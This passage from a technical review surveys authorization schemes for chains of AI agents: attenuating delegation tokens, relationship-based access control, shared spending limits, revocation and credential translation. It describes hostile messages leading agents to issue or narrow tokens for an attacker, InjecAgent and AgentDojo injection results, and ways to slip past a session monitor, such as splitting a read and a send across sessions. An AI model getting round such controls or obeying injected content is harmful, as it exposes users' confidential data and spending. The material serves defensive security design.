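| Model Context Protocol | Access to a tool server and validation of tokens | The intent behind a call and the source of its arguments |
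| Agent2Agent, as of 2025 | How agents advertise themselves and connect securely | Rules on who may contact whom, and their enforcement |

The third row follows *AgentCap*'s account of the protocol. The last row follows Syros and colleagues, who reviewed Google's Agent2Agent protocol soon after its release.

### Deriving a narrower token offline

In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, Reece (2026) says a solution should let an agent pass on part of its authority through several other agents. Each step should only narrow that authority, and the result should be verifiable end to end.

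*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a format that does this without contacting a server at each handoff. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The IETF lists it as an individual draft that is not on track to become a standard. Niyikiza is affiliated with Tenuo, and the draft's reference implementation has the same name.

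Each token has these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `jti` | A unique identifier |
| `iss` | The signer: the issuer's address in a root token, or a hash of the signing key in a child |
| `iat`, `exp` | Times of issue and expiry |
| `cnf` | The holder's public key |
| `del_depth` | The token's position in the chain, starting at 0 |
| `del_max_depth` | The highest position allowed |
| `par_hash` | A hash of the parent token (absent in the root) |
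| `authorization_details` | The permitted tools, with constraints on their arguments |

To create a child token, the holder selects some or all of the tools in its own token and keeps or tightens each constraint. It sets an expiry no later than that of its own token, adds 1 to the depth, and inserts the recipient's public key and a hash of its own token. It then signs the result with its private key.

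A constraint can require, for example, an exact value, a value from a list or a number in a range. Once a tool has any constraint, the call must supply every argument that the constraints name and no others. If the token limits only the recipient of an email, an agent cannot add a blind copy, because the token does not mention that argument.

When an agent makes a call, it presents the whole chain. The service verifies it as follows and refuses the call if any check fails:

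1. The root token has a valid signature from a trusted issuer, depth 0, no parent hash and an expiry time in the future.
2. For each parent and child, the key in the parent's `cnf` field verifies the child's signature, and the child's `par_hash` matches the parent.
3. Each child's depth is one more than its parent's and within its parent's ceiling. Its own ceiling and expiry do not exceed its parent's.
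4. Every tool in the child is also in the parent, with constraints at least as strict.
5. The last token permits the requested tool and arguments.
6. The last token's holder has signed a fresh proof that names that token, the tool and the exact arguments.

If C(T) is the set of calls that token T permits, the fourth check ensures that C(child) ⊆ C(parent). By the same induction as for DelegateGuard, the last token can therefore permit only calls that the root permits.

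### Three hops and a rejected token

Suppose the firm's issuer gives its orchestrator a token for the document store. The orchestrator delegates to a coordinator at the formatting company, which delegates to a typesetter. The last row shows a different token that the coordinator might issue:

| Token | Holder | Depth and ceiling | Expires | Documents it can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T₀ | Orchestrator | 0 of 2 | 15:00 | Contract, summary, style guide |
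| T₁ | Coordinator | 1 of 2 | 14:30 | Summary, style guide |
| T₂ | Typesetter | 2 of 2 | 14:20 | Summary |
| T₂′ | Typesetter | 2 of 2 | 14:20 | Summary, contract |

The typesetter can use T₀, T₁ and T₂ to read the summary. The store can check the chain with only the public key of the firm's issuer, so it needs no account for the typesetter or connection to the formatting company.

Suppose a hostile message persuades the coordinator to issue T₂′. Its signature, depth, expiry and parent hash are all valid, but T₁ does not include the contract, so the fourth check fails. The store refuses every call made with T₂′, even a request for the summary.

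T₀ does include the contract, but the coordinator cannot present T₂′ as a child of T₀, because the coordinator signed T₂′ and the store would require the orchestrator's signature. The depth and parent hash would also be wrong.

The parent hash also ties T₂ to a single job's token when the coordinator holds tokens from the firm for two similar jobs. Without the hash, the coordinator could present T₂ under the other job's token and so use an approval given for different work.

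The scheme controls who can fetch the summary, but not what the formatting company does with it. Niyikiza acknowledges that a token does not control which permitted calls an agent makes, in what order or how often. A misled agent can also narrow a token to suit an attacker. For example, if the firm allows mail to either the legal or the finance department, the agent could restrict the next token to the wrong one.

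The comparison rules sometimes reject a child token that is narrower than its parent. For example, a parent that allows any recipient except one cannot have a child that names a single permitted recipient, because the draft does not define that comparison. These rejections are safe but inconvenient. Niyikiza regards the rules as the new part of the design and says that their formal verification is still in progress.

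Tokens are signed but not encrypted, so the formatting company can read T₀ as well as T₁. It learns that the firm has a contract under that name, and that fact may be confidential. Neutral document identifiers would help.

The March 2026 version of the draft had separate tokens for delegating and for calling tools, and required a different key when an agent derived one type from the other. Niyikiza meant this to separate planning from acting. But an agent could presumably have created a second key and issued itself a token for calling tools, so the June version lost little by dropping the distinction.

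### The Agent Delegation Chain

In *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, Asor (2026) proposes the Agent Delegation Chain, a format similar to Niyikiza's, and hopes to merge the two. The draft is also an individual Internet-Draft without standards status, and Asor lists an affiliation with Attenu. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) instead puts a chain in a web request header, and it also requires the verifier to check every link.

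Asor's tokens share the depth, parent-hash and holder-key fields but describe authority with dotted names, such as `crm.read`. A parent token with `crm.*` covers `crm.read` and `crm.x.y.z`, but not `crmx.read`. Limits such as a maximum number of rows apply alongside these names, and a child token must keep or tighten each of its parent's limits. Tokens can also refer to a list of revoked tokens, which a service can store and consult offline. Niyikiza leaves revocation to a later document.

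Asor's verification has eight steps: signatures, parent hashes, depth, narrowing, time, proof of the holder's key, revocation and the requested action. As published in September 2026, these steps have three problems.

The first step in Asor's draft requires every signature to verify, but specifies the key only for the root token. Niyikiza requires the parent's holder to sign each child. If an implementer of Asor's draft accepted any key for later tokens, someone who copied a parent token could create a child without the parent's private key. He would insert his own key, copy the parent's authority, compute the hash and sign, and the other checks would pass.

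An intermediate agent also cannot stop further delegation. It can lower `del_max_depth` in the token it passes on, and later tokens must not raise it, but the verifier checks the chain's length only against the root's value. If the root allows five tokens and the orchestrator lowers the limit to two, the verifier still accepts a third token.

The third problem is compatibility. Niyikiza's and Asor's drafts both include a request to record the field name `del_max_depth` in the IETF's registry, but they define the field differently. In Niyikiza's draft, it is the highest position allowed, so a value of 2 permits three tokens, as in the example. In Asor's, it is the length of the chain, so a value of 2 permits only two tokens.

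These faults are easy to correct. But neither draft reports tests with language-model agents, so the evidence for each format is its design and, for Niyikiza's, a software test suite.

### Choosing the first scope

A chain can only narrow what the root token grants, so someone has to choose that grant well. In Niyikiza's draft, the agent requests tools and constraints, and the server may grant less than the agent requested. The server should check that the agent is entitled to each tool, but the draft leaves the method to the operator. The draft's example request uses an OAuth procedure in which the agent authenticates as itself, with no user involved. The token format also deliberately omits the user's identity. Unless the operator adds a link to the user's request, the document store can verify every handoff but has no record of what she asked for. If an orchestrator reads the contract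 before requesting a token, the clause may lead it to request too much access.

Syros and colleagues summarise authenticated delegation, a framework by South and colleagues in which the user registers her agent and issues it a delegation token, and the system translates her instructions into structured permissions for review. They note that the framework had not been implemented. CAPMAS automates the choice of privileges by matching them to the user's query.

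A model that interprets the task can set a much narrower scope than a fixed list can. If the user wants one summary formatted, the model can limit the scope to that document, while a fixed scope for the formatting company might cover every document it ever needs to format. But models sometimes grant too much or too little, as Noyan's classifier did.

A scope that is too broad is harder to notice than one that is too narrow, because the job still succeeds instead of failing. Perhaps nobody notices until an agent misuses the extra permission, and by then another company may have the contract.

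It seems better to set a fixed limit on each outside organisation's permissions and allow a model only to narrow it. The two firms can review the limit when they sign their agreement. The list of permissions will usually be short, because a formatting company, for example, needs few of the firm's tools. A model can then use the user's original request to choose the documents, and fixed code can check that its choice stays within the limit.

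The model should probably narrow the rules only once, before the work leaves the firm. In the *MasDrift* tests, with one pair of models, agents completed far less of the required work when a model narrowed the rules at every handoff than when a gate applied the original rules throughout. A typesetter in another organisation that receives too little authority would also be harder to help, because it can't ask the user what she meant and no agent between them can widen the token.

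## Relationship graphs, shared limits and revocation

A signed token records what its issuer allowed at the time of signing, so it cannot reflect later changes, such as the user cancelling the job or another agent using up a shared limit. A system can account for these changes by storing delegations as records and checking them each time an agent acts.

### Permissions derived from relationships

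Relationship-based access control stores facts that each link an object to a subject, such as "the user is a viewer of the contracts folder", and uses rules to derive permissions from them. A rule might let anyone who can view a folder view the documents in it. To check a request, the system looks for a chain of stored facts that the rules accept. Deleting a fact takes effect at the next check, with no token to recall. Google's Zanzibar works this way. OpenFGA, an open-source system modelled on it, also lets a fact carry a condition, such as an expiry time.

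In *Overlaying Governance*, which appeared in June 2026, Ibrahim and Li add agents to this kind of system. They distinguish six types of delegation:

| Type | What the delegate may do |
|---|---|
| Full | Anything the delegator may do |
| Scoped | Use some of the delegator's actions or resources |
| Conditional | Act only while a condition holds, such as being in a given region |
| Depth-bounded | Pass the authority on at most K times |
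| Temporal | Act only within set times |
| Group | Act only if enough principals approve, such as two out of three |

The last type needs a separate component to confirm the approvals, because the underlying rules have no general way to count.

In this model, a scope is a part of the organisation, such as a project or a department, and can contain other scopes. An agent may view a document only if a chain of delegations connects the agent to a person who may view the document, and the agent has an active session in the document's scope or in a scope that contains it.

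For the contract job, the store might hold these facts:

```
user          is a viewer of     summary folder
user          delegates to       orchestrator   (until 15:00)
orchestrator  delegates to       worker
worker        has a session in   contracts project
summary folder is in             contracts project
```

The worker can view the summary. It loses access at 15:00, or earlier if someone removes the session or either delegation.

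### Adding agents without rewriting the policy

A firm that already has rules for its staff would not want to write them again for agents. Ibrahim and Li therefore define an operator that leaves each existing rule in place and adds an alternative. For a document o, the new set of viewers is

viewers′(o) = viewers(o) ∪ (in_scope(o) ∩ delegated(o))

where in_scope(o) contains the agents with a suitable session, and delegated(o) contains those that a chain connects to a human viewer. The operator requires, among other things, that agents are a new type of principal and that every chain starts with someone who already has the permission.

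Existing principals keep exactly the same permissions, because the added set contains only agents. If an agent may view a document, then some person may view it, a valid chain leads from that person to the agent, and the agent has a session in a suitable scope. This holds because an agent cannot be in the old set, so it must be in both of the new ones. An agent therefore loses access as soon as no person satisfies all of these conditions for it.

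The second result compares an agent with the person at the start of the chain, not with the agent that delegated to it. If the orchestrator has a session in the contracts project and the worker has one in the whole department, the worker could read folders that the orchestrator cannot. Ibrahim and Li leave a formal treatment of attenuation to future work, so the component that records sessions has to keep each worker's scope within its parent's.

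The person at the start of the chain may also differ from the person who asked for the work. Suppose a colleague who isn't allowed to read the contract uses the same formatting worker as the user. The published check takes only an agent, a permission and a document, so while the worker has a session in the contract's scope, it can read the contract even for the colleague, making the worker a confused deputy. A condition tying each request to one person's task would prevent this.

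Ibrahim and Li measured how much the extra facts slowed checks on models of Google Drive and Slack. In the largest case, with 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 facts, the median check took 6.83 milliseconds, 30% longer than without agents, while the mean was 2.2 times as long, so a minority of checks became much slower. Only the runs with agents included updates, so the larger graph may not explain all of the slowdown. The tests involved no language models or attacks.

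### Limits that attenuation cannot enforce

Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two others, each of which may also buy one. Neither exceeds its own limit, but together they can buy two.

The problem grows with the number of agents. Suppose the task allows b purchases and the orchestrator gives n workers the limits b₁, …, bₙ, each no greater than b. Every limit passes an attenuation test, yet the workers can together make

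b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ nb

purchases, with equality when each receives the full limit. If every worker does the same with n workers of its own, and so on for d levels, the agents at the lowest level alone can make nᵈb purchases. With three workers per agent and two levels, that is nine items for a task that allowed one. Per-token budgets like AgentCap's have this weakness unless something also tracks the total. If agents can create tokens offline, the service that checks them cannot know how large n is, so the total has no fixed bound.

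The rule that works counts an agent's own spending and all of its children's limits together. If agent A spends c_A and has the limit B_A, then

c_A + Σ B_child ≤ B_A

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves by induction that this keeps the total within the root's limit. An agent A with no children spends at most B_A. If every child's subtree stays within that child's limit, A's subtree spends at most c_A + Σ B_child, which is at most B_A.

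Dividing a limit in advance can be wasteful, because the orchestrator has to choose which worker may buy the item, and the other worker may find the better offer. A shared record avoids this. *FactGate* (2026) describes a gateway for agents' database queries that keeps one ledger for a grant and all its descendants. A descendant can repeat a query already counted in the ledger without adding to the shared total, but new facts do add to it.

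A shared record needs atomic reservation, which checks the limit and reserves part of it in one indivisible step. Otherwise, both workers could read "one left" before either subtracts anything, and both would buy. With atomic reservation, the first request reduces the count to zero and the second fails. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for such systems, requires both the rule on sums and atomic accounting.

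Atomic reservation works only if both workers can reach the same record. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that no protocol can let disconnected workers share an unassigned unit safely. A disconnected worker cannot tell whether the other has already spent it. If both may spend it, they can overspend, so someone must assign it to one of them beforehand.

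### Timeouts and retries

Even a correct division of the budget can fail when a reply gets lost. In Zhu and Wang's example, the user allows two payments and the coordinator gives workers A and B one each:

| Event | Units still on the books | Payments made |
|---|---|---|
| A and B receive one unit each | 2 | 0 |
| B pays | 1 | 1 |
| A sends a payment request, but the reply is lost | 1, reserved for A | 1 |
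| The controller assumes A has failed and refunds its unit | 1, available again | 1 |
| B spends the refunded unit | 0 | 2 |
| A's original request goes through | 0 | 3 |

Refunding A's unit after a timeout is a mistake, because a timeout does not show that the payment failed. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the unit stays reserved until the payment gateway provides authenticated evidence of the outcome. If that evidence never arrives, the system can write the unit off but cannot spend it again. The user may therefore get only one payment when she allowed two, which is usually better than exceeding her limit when payments are irreversible.

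Zhu and Wang checked a bounded model of the protocol and tested an implementation by crashing its processes at chosen points. Spending stayed within the budget in both, but the guarantee depends on every payment passing through the gateway and on the gateway reporting outcomes correctly. They did not test the implementation with hosted language models.

Services usually guard against repeated requests with an identifier that stays the same across attempts, so that they can recognise a duplicate. This is less reliable with agents because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, an agent may respond to a timeout by changing the arguments, splitting the order or using a different tool. If the orchestrator tries a second shop after the first fails to answer, neither shop can tell that the two orders were meant to be one. A reservation outside the agent still works, provided both shops' tools draw on it.

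### Session budgets in Bounded Agents

*Bounded Agents* sets six limits on each session, covering delegation depth, cumulative "blast radius" (a score for how much damage an action could do), irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across domains and computing cost. An agent inherits the amount its parent has already used, so delegation cannot reset the count.

The infrastructure gives every resource a blast-radius score between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, a shared team document scores 0.40 and an external email 0.78, so an agent with 0.50 of its budget left could use the document but not send the email. By the first theorem, the set of resources an agent can reach is never larger than its parent's.

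That theorem has the same gap as attenuation, because it compares an agent only with its parent, not with its siblings. If a parent with 0.50 left creates two workers, each can inherit the parent's consumption and then spend the remaining 0.50. One counter for the whole session would prevent this, but the theorem does not require one. The comparison with the parent also needs live records, because the child's count has to rise if the parent spends more after delegating, and a token the child already holds cannot update that count.

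The system has a list of prohibited combinations of actions, such as reading confidential data and sending external mail in the same session. The second theorem is that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome if, for each such outcome, the list contains at least one pair of actions required to produce it. The list must also stay fixed during the session, and the monitor must admit actions one at a time. If it checked one worker's read and another's message simultaneously, it could allow both because neither would be in the history yet.

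The completeness of the list matters most. On InjecAgent, a complete list blocked all 544 data-stealing attacks, but removing a single pair let 39.9% through. The author wrote the lists for each benchmark's domain, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the monitor enforces them. Even with the complete list, 60.4% of InjecAgent's direct-harm attacks succeeded because they needed only one action, which the agent had permission to take. An attacker can also evade the monitor by reading data in one session and sending it in another, because the history does not carry over.

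The AgentDojo test simulated a fully compromised model by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. Of 609 attacks, 18 succeeded, and none of those sent data out. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the monitor reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points with simulated approvals and by 13.9 without them.

### Withdrawing one delegation from a diamond

Suppose a contracts orchestrator and a records orchestrator both let the same formatting worker read the style guide, and the worker passes that permission to a typesetter:

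```
          user
         /    \
 contracts    records
         \    /
         worker
            |
        typesetter
```

If the contracts orchestrator withdraws its delegation, a rule that revokes all access below the withdrawn edge would cut off both the worker and the typesetter, even though the records orchestrator still authorises them.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for cases like this. Let G be the graph of delegations and reach(G) the agents connected to a root, here the user. Withdrawing edge e should remove

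reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

which is the set of agents that were reachable before and are not reachable afterwards. In the diamond, the worker and the typesetter remain reachable through the records orchestrator, so the set is empty. If the records orchestrator had never delegated to the worker, both would be in it.

DelegateGuard's subtree revocation is less disruptive than this comparison suggests, because it removes individual grants. The worker would hold two grants and lose only the one from the contracts orchestrator. But the typesetter's grant has a single parent, so if the worker derived it from the withdrawn grant, the typesetter would lose access until the worker issued a new one. Under VERA's rule, the typesetter would keep its access.

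Both paths must grant the same permission. If the contracts orchestrator had authorised the worker to read the contract and the records orchestrator had authorised it to read only the style guide, the second path would not justify keeping access to the contract. The system therefore needs to apply the rule to each permission separately.

Withdrawals also have to be processed together. Removing either edge into the worker alone affects nobody, so a system that computes the two results separately and combines them will revoke nothing. Removing both edges first correctly revokes the worker and the typesetter. In random graphs, combining separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sampled cases.

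Liu and colleagues replayed traces from workflows built with LangGraph. In all 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another valid path, VERA's rule preserved the agent and cutting the subtree removed it. The rule's definition guarantees this result, and the traces repeat 25 cases 20 times each, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the problem arises. Better evidence that the problem could matter comes from 28 public LangGraph applications, where 31 of the 47 graphs had a node with more than one parent. However, those graphs show which step can follow which, and a step is not necessarily a delegation.

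The rule assumes that any one path is enough. A policy that requires two orchestrators to agree would need a different calculation, because withdrawing either approval should end access. The rule is also unsuitable when the operator withdraws a delegation because the worker is compromised. In that case, the operator should revoke the worker itself, even if others still trust it.

### What revocation cannot undo

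VERA determines who should lose access but does not specify how the revocation reaches the services that enforce it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) describes a workflow whose permissions are cached at eight tool gateways. After the revocation, four of the gateways still hold the old permission and can keep changing files and database records.

Liu and colleagues suggest allowing for v(TTL + δ) operations after a revocation, where v is the agent's rate of calls, TTL is how long a service may rely on its cached copy, and δ is the delay in delivering the update. This adds a delivery delay to the corrected bound for SentinelAgent. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) compares the problem to processors reading stale values from their own copies of shared memory. One of its remedies is to cap the number of uses, which protects better against a fast agent than a time limit does.

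Zhou and Zhang explain that the effect of a revocation depends on how far the work has progressed. If the user revokes access before the orchestrator opens the contract, the orchestrator never reads it. If the text is already in the orchestrator's context or in shared memory, revoking access to the document store does not remove it, and the system needs separate controls on what the agents do with it. If the orchestrator has already submitted a message to the mail service, revoking the orchestrator's credential does not cancel the message; the mail service would have to cancel it.

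Unlike an unwanted purchase, which can be refunded, a contract cannot be recalled once the outside address has received it. It therefore makes sense to check for revocation immediately before any message leaves the firm, even if agents may rely on a cached result when reading the style guide.

### How a credential can lose a restriction

These records are useless if the service that carries out the action never receives the restrictions in them. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send a summary, S, to Alice. The written policy records the content and recipient correctly, but the system then issues a credential that permits sending any mail to anyone.

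The policy allows one effect, send(S, Alice). The credential allows send(x, r) for any content x and any recipient r, including send(S, Bob). If the agent addresses the summary to Bob, the mail service verifies that the credential is genuine and covers sending mail, then delivers the message. Each component performs its own check correctly, but the restriction to S and Alice was lost when the system translated the policy into a credential.

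Zhou and Zhang state the general requirement as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E gives the effects that those controls allow, α translates the effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits. The test requires the policy to permit every effect that the implementation allows. The email system fails because its controls allow an agent to send S to Bob and the policy does not, even if no agent ever writes to Bob.

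Attenuation does not fix this, because every later token could be narrower than "may send mail", for instance by expiring sooner, and still allow a message to Bob. Either the credential must carry the recipient and content restrictions to a service that can check them, or a gateway must check them before the request reaches the mail service.

Mistakes in the translation α can go unnoticed. Suppose Alice's address forwards everything to Bob. If α lists only Alice as a recipient of messages to that address, the system passes the test even though Bob receives the summary. To be safe, α has to include every recipient the message might reach.

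When a policy limits a total, the sets contain whole histories instead of single effects. A policy allowing one purchase permits the history "buy" but not "buy, buy". Two credentials that each allow one purchase would pass the test separately but fail it together.

An implementation that blocked everything would satisfy the condition, so satisfying it doesn't show that an implementation is useful. The condition can also stop holding even if the policy and credentials stay the same. If the formatting tool's developer starts sending pages to an outside service, the tool's name and arguments may not change, but each call now discloses the page to someone the user never approved. Zhou and Zhang propose that each tool come with a description of the resources it uses, the data it sends and who receives that data. Someone then has to compare the description with the existing grants whenever the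 tool changes, and for a hosted tool, the firm may have to rely on the developer's assurance that it hasn't changed.
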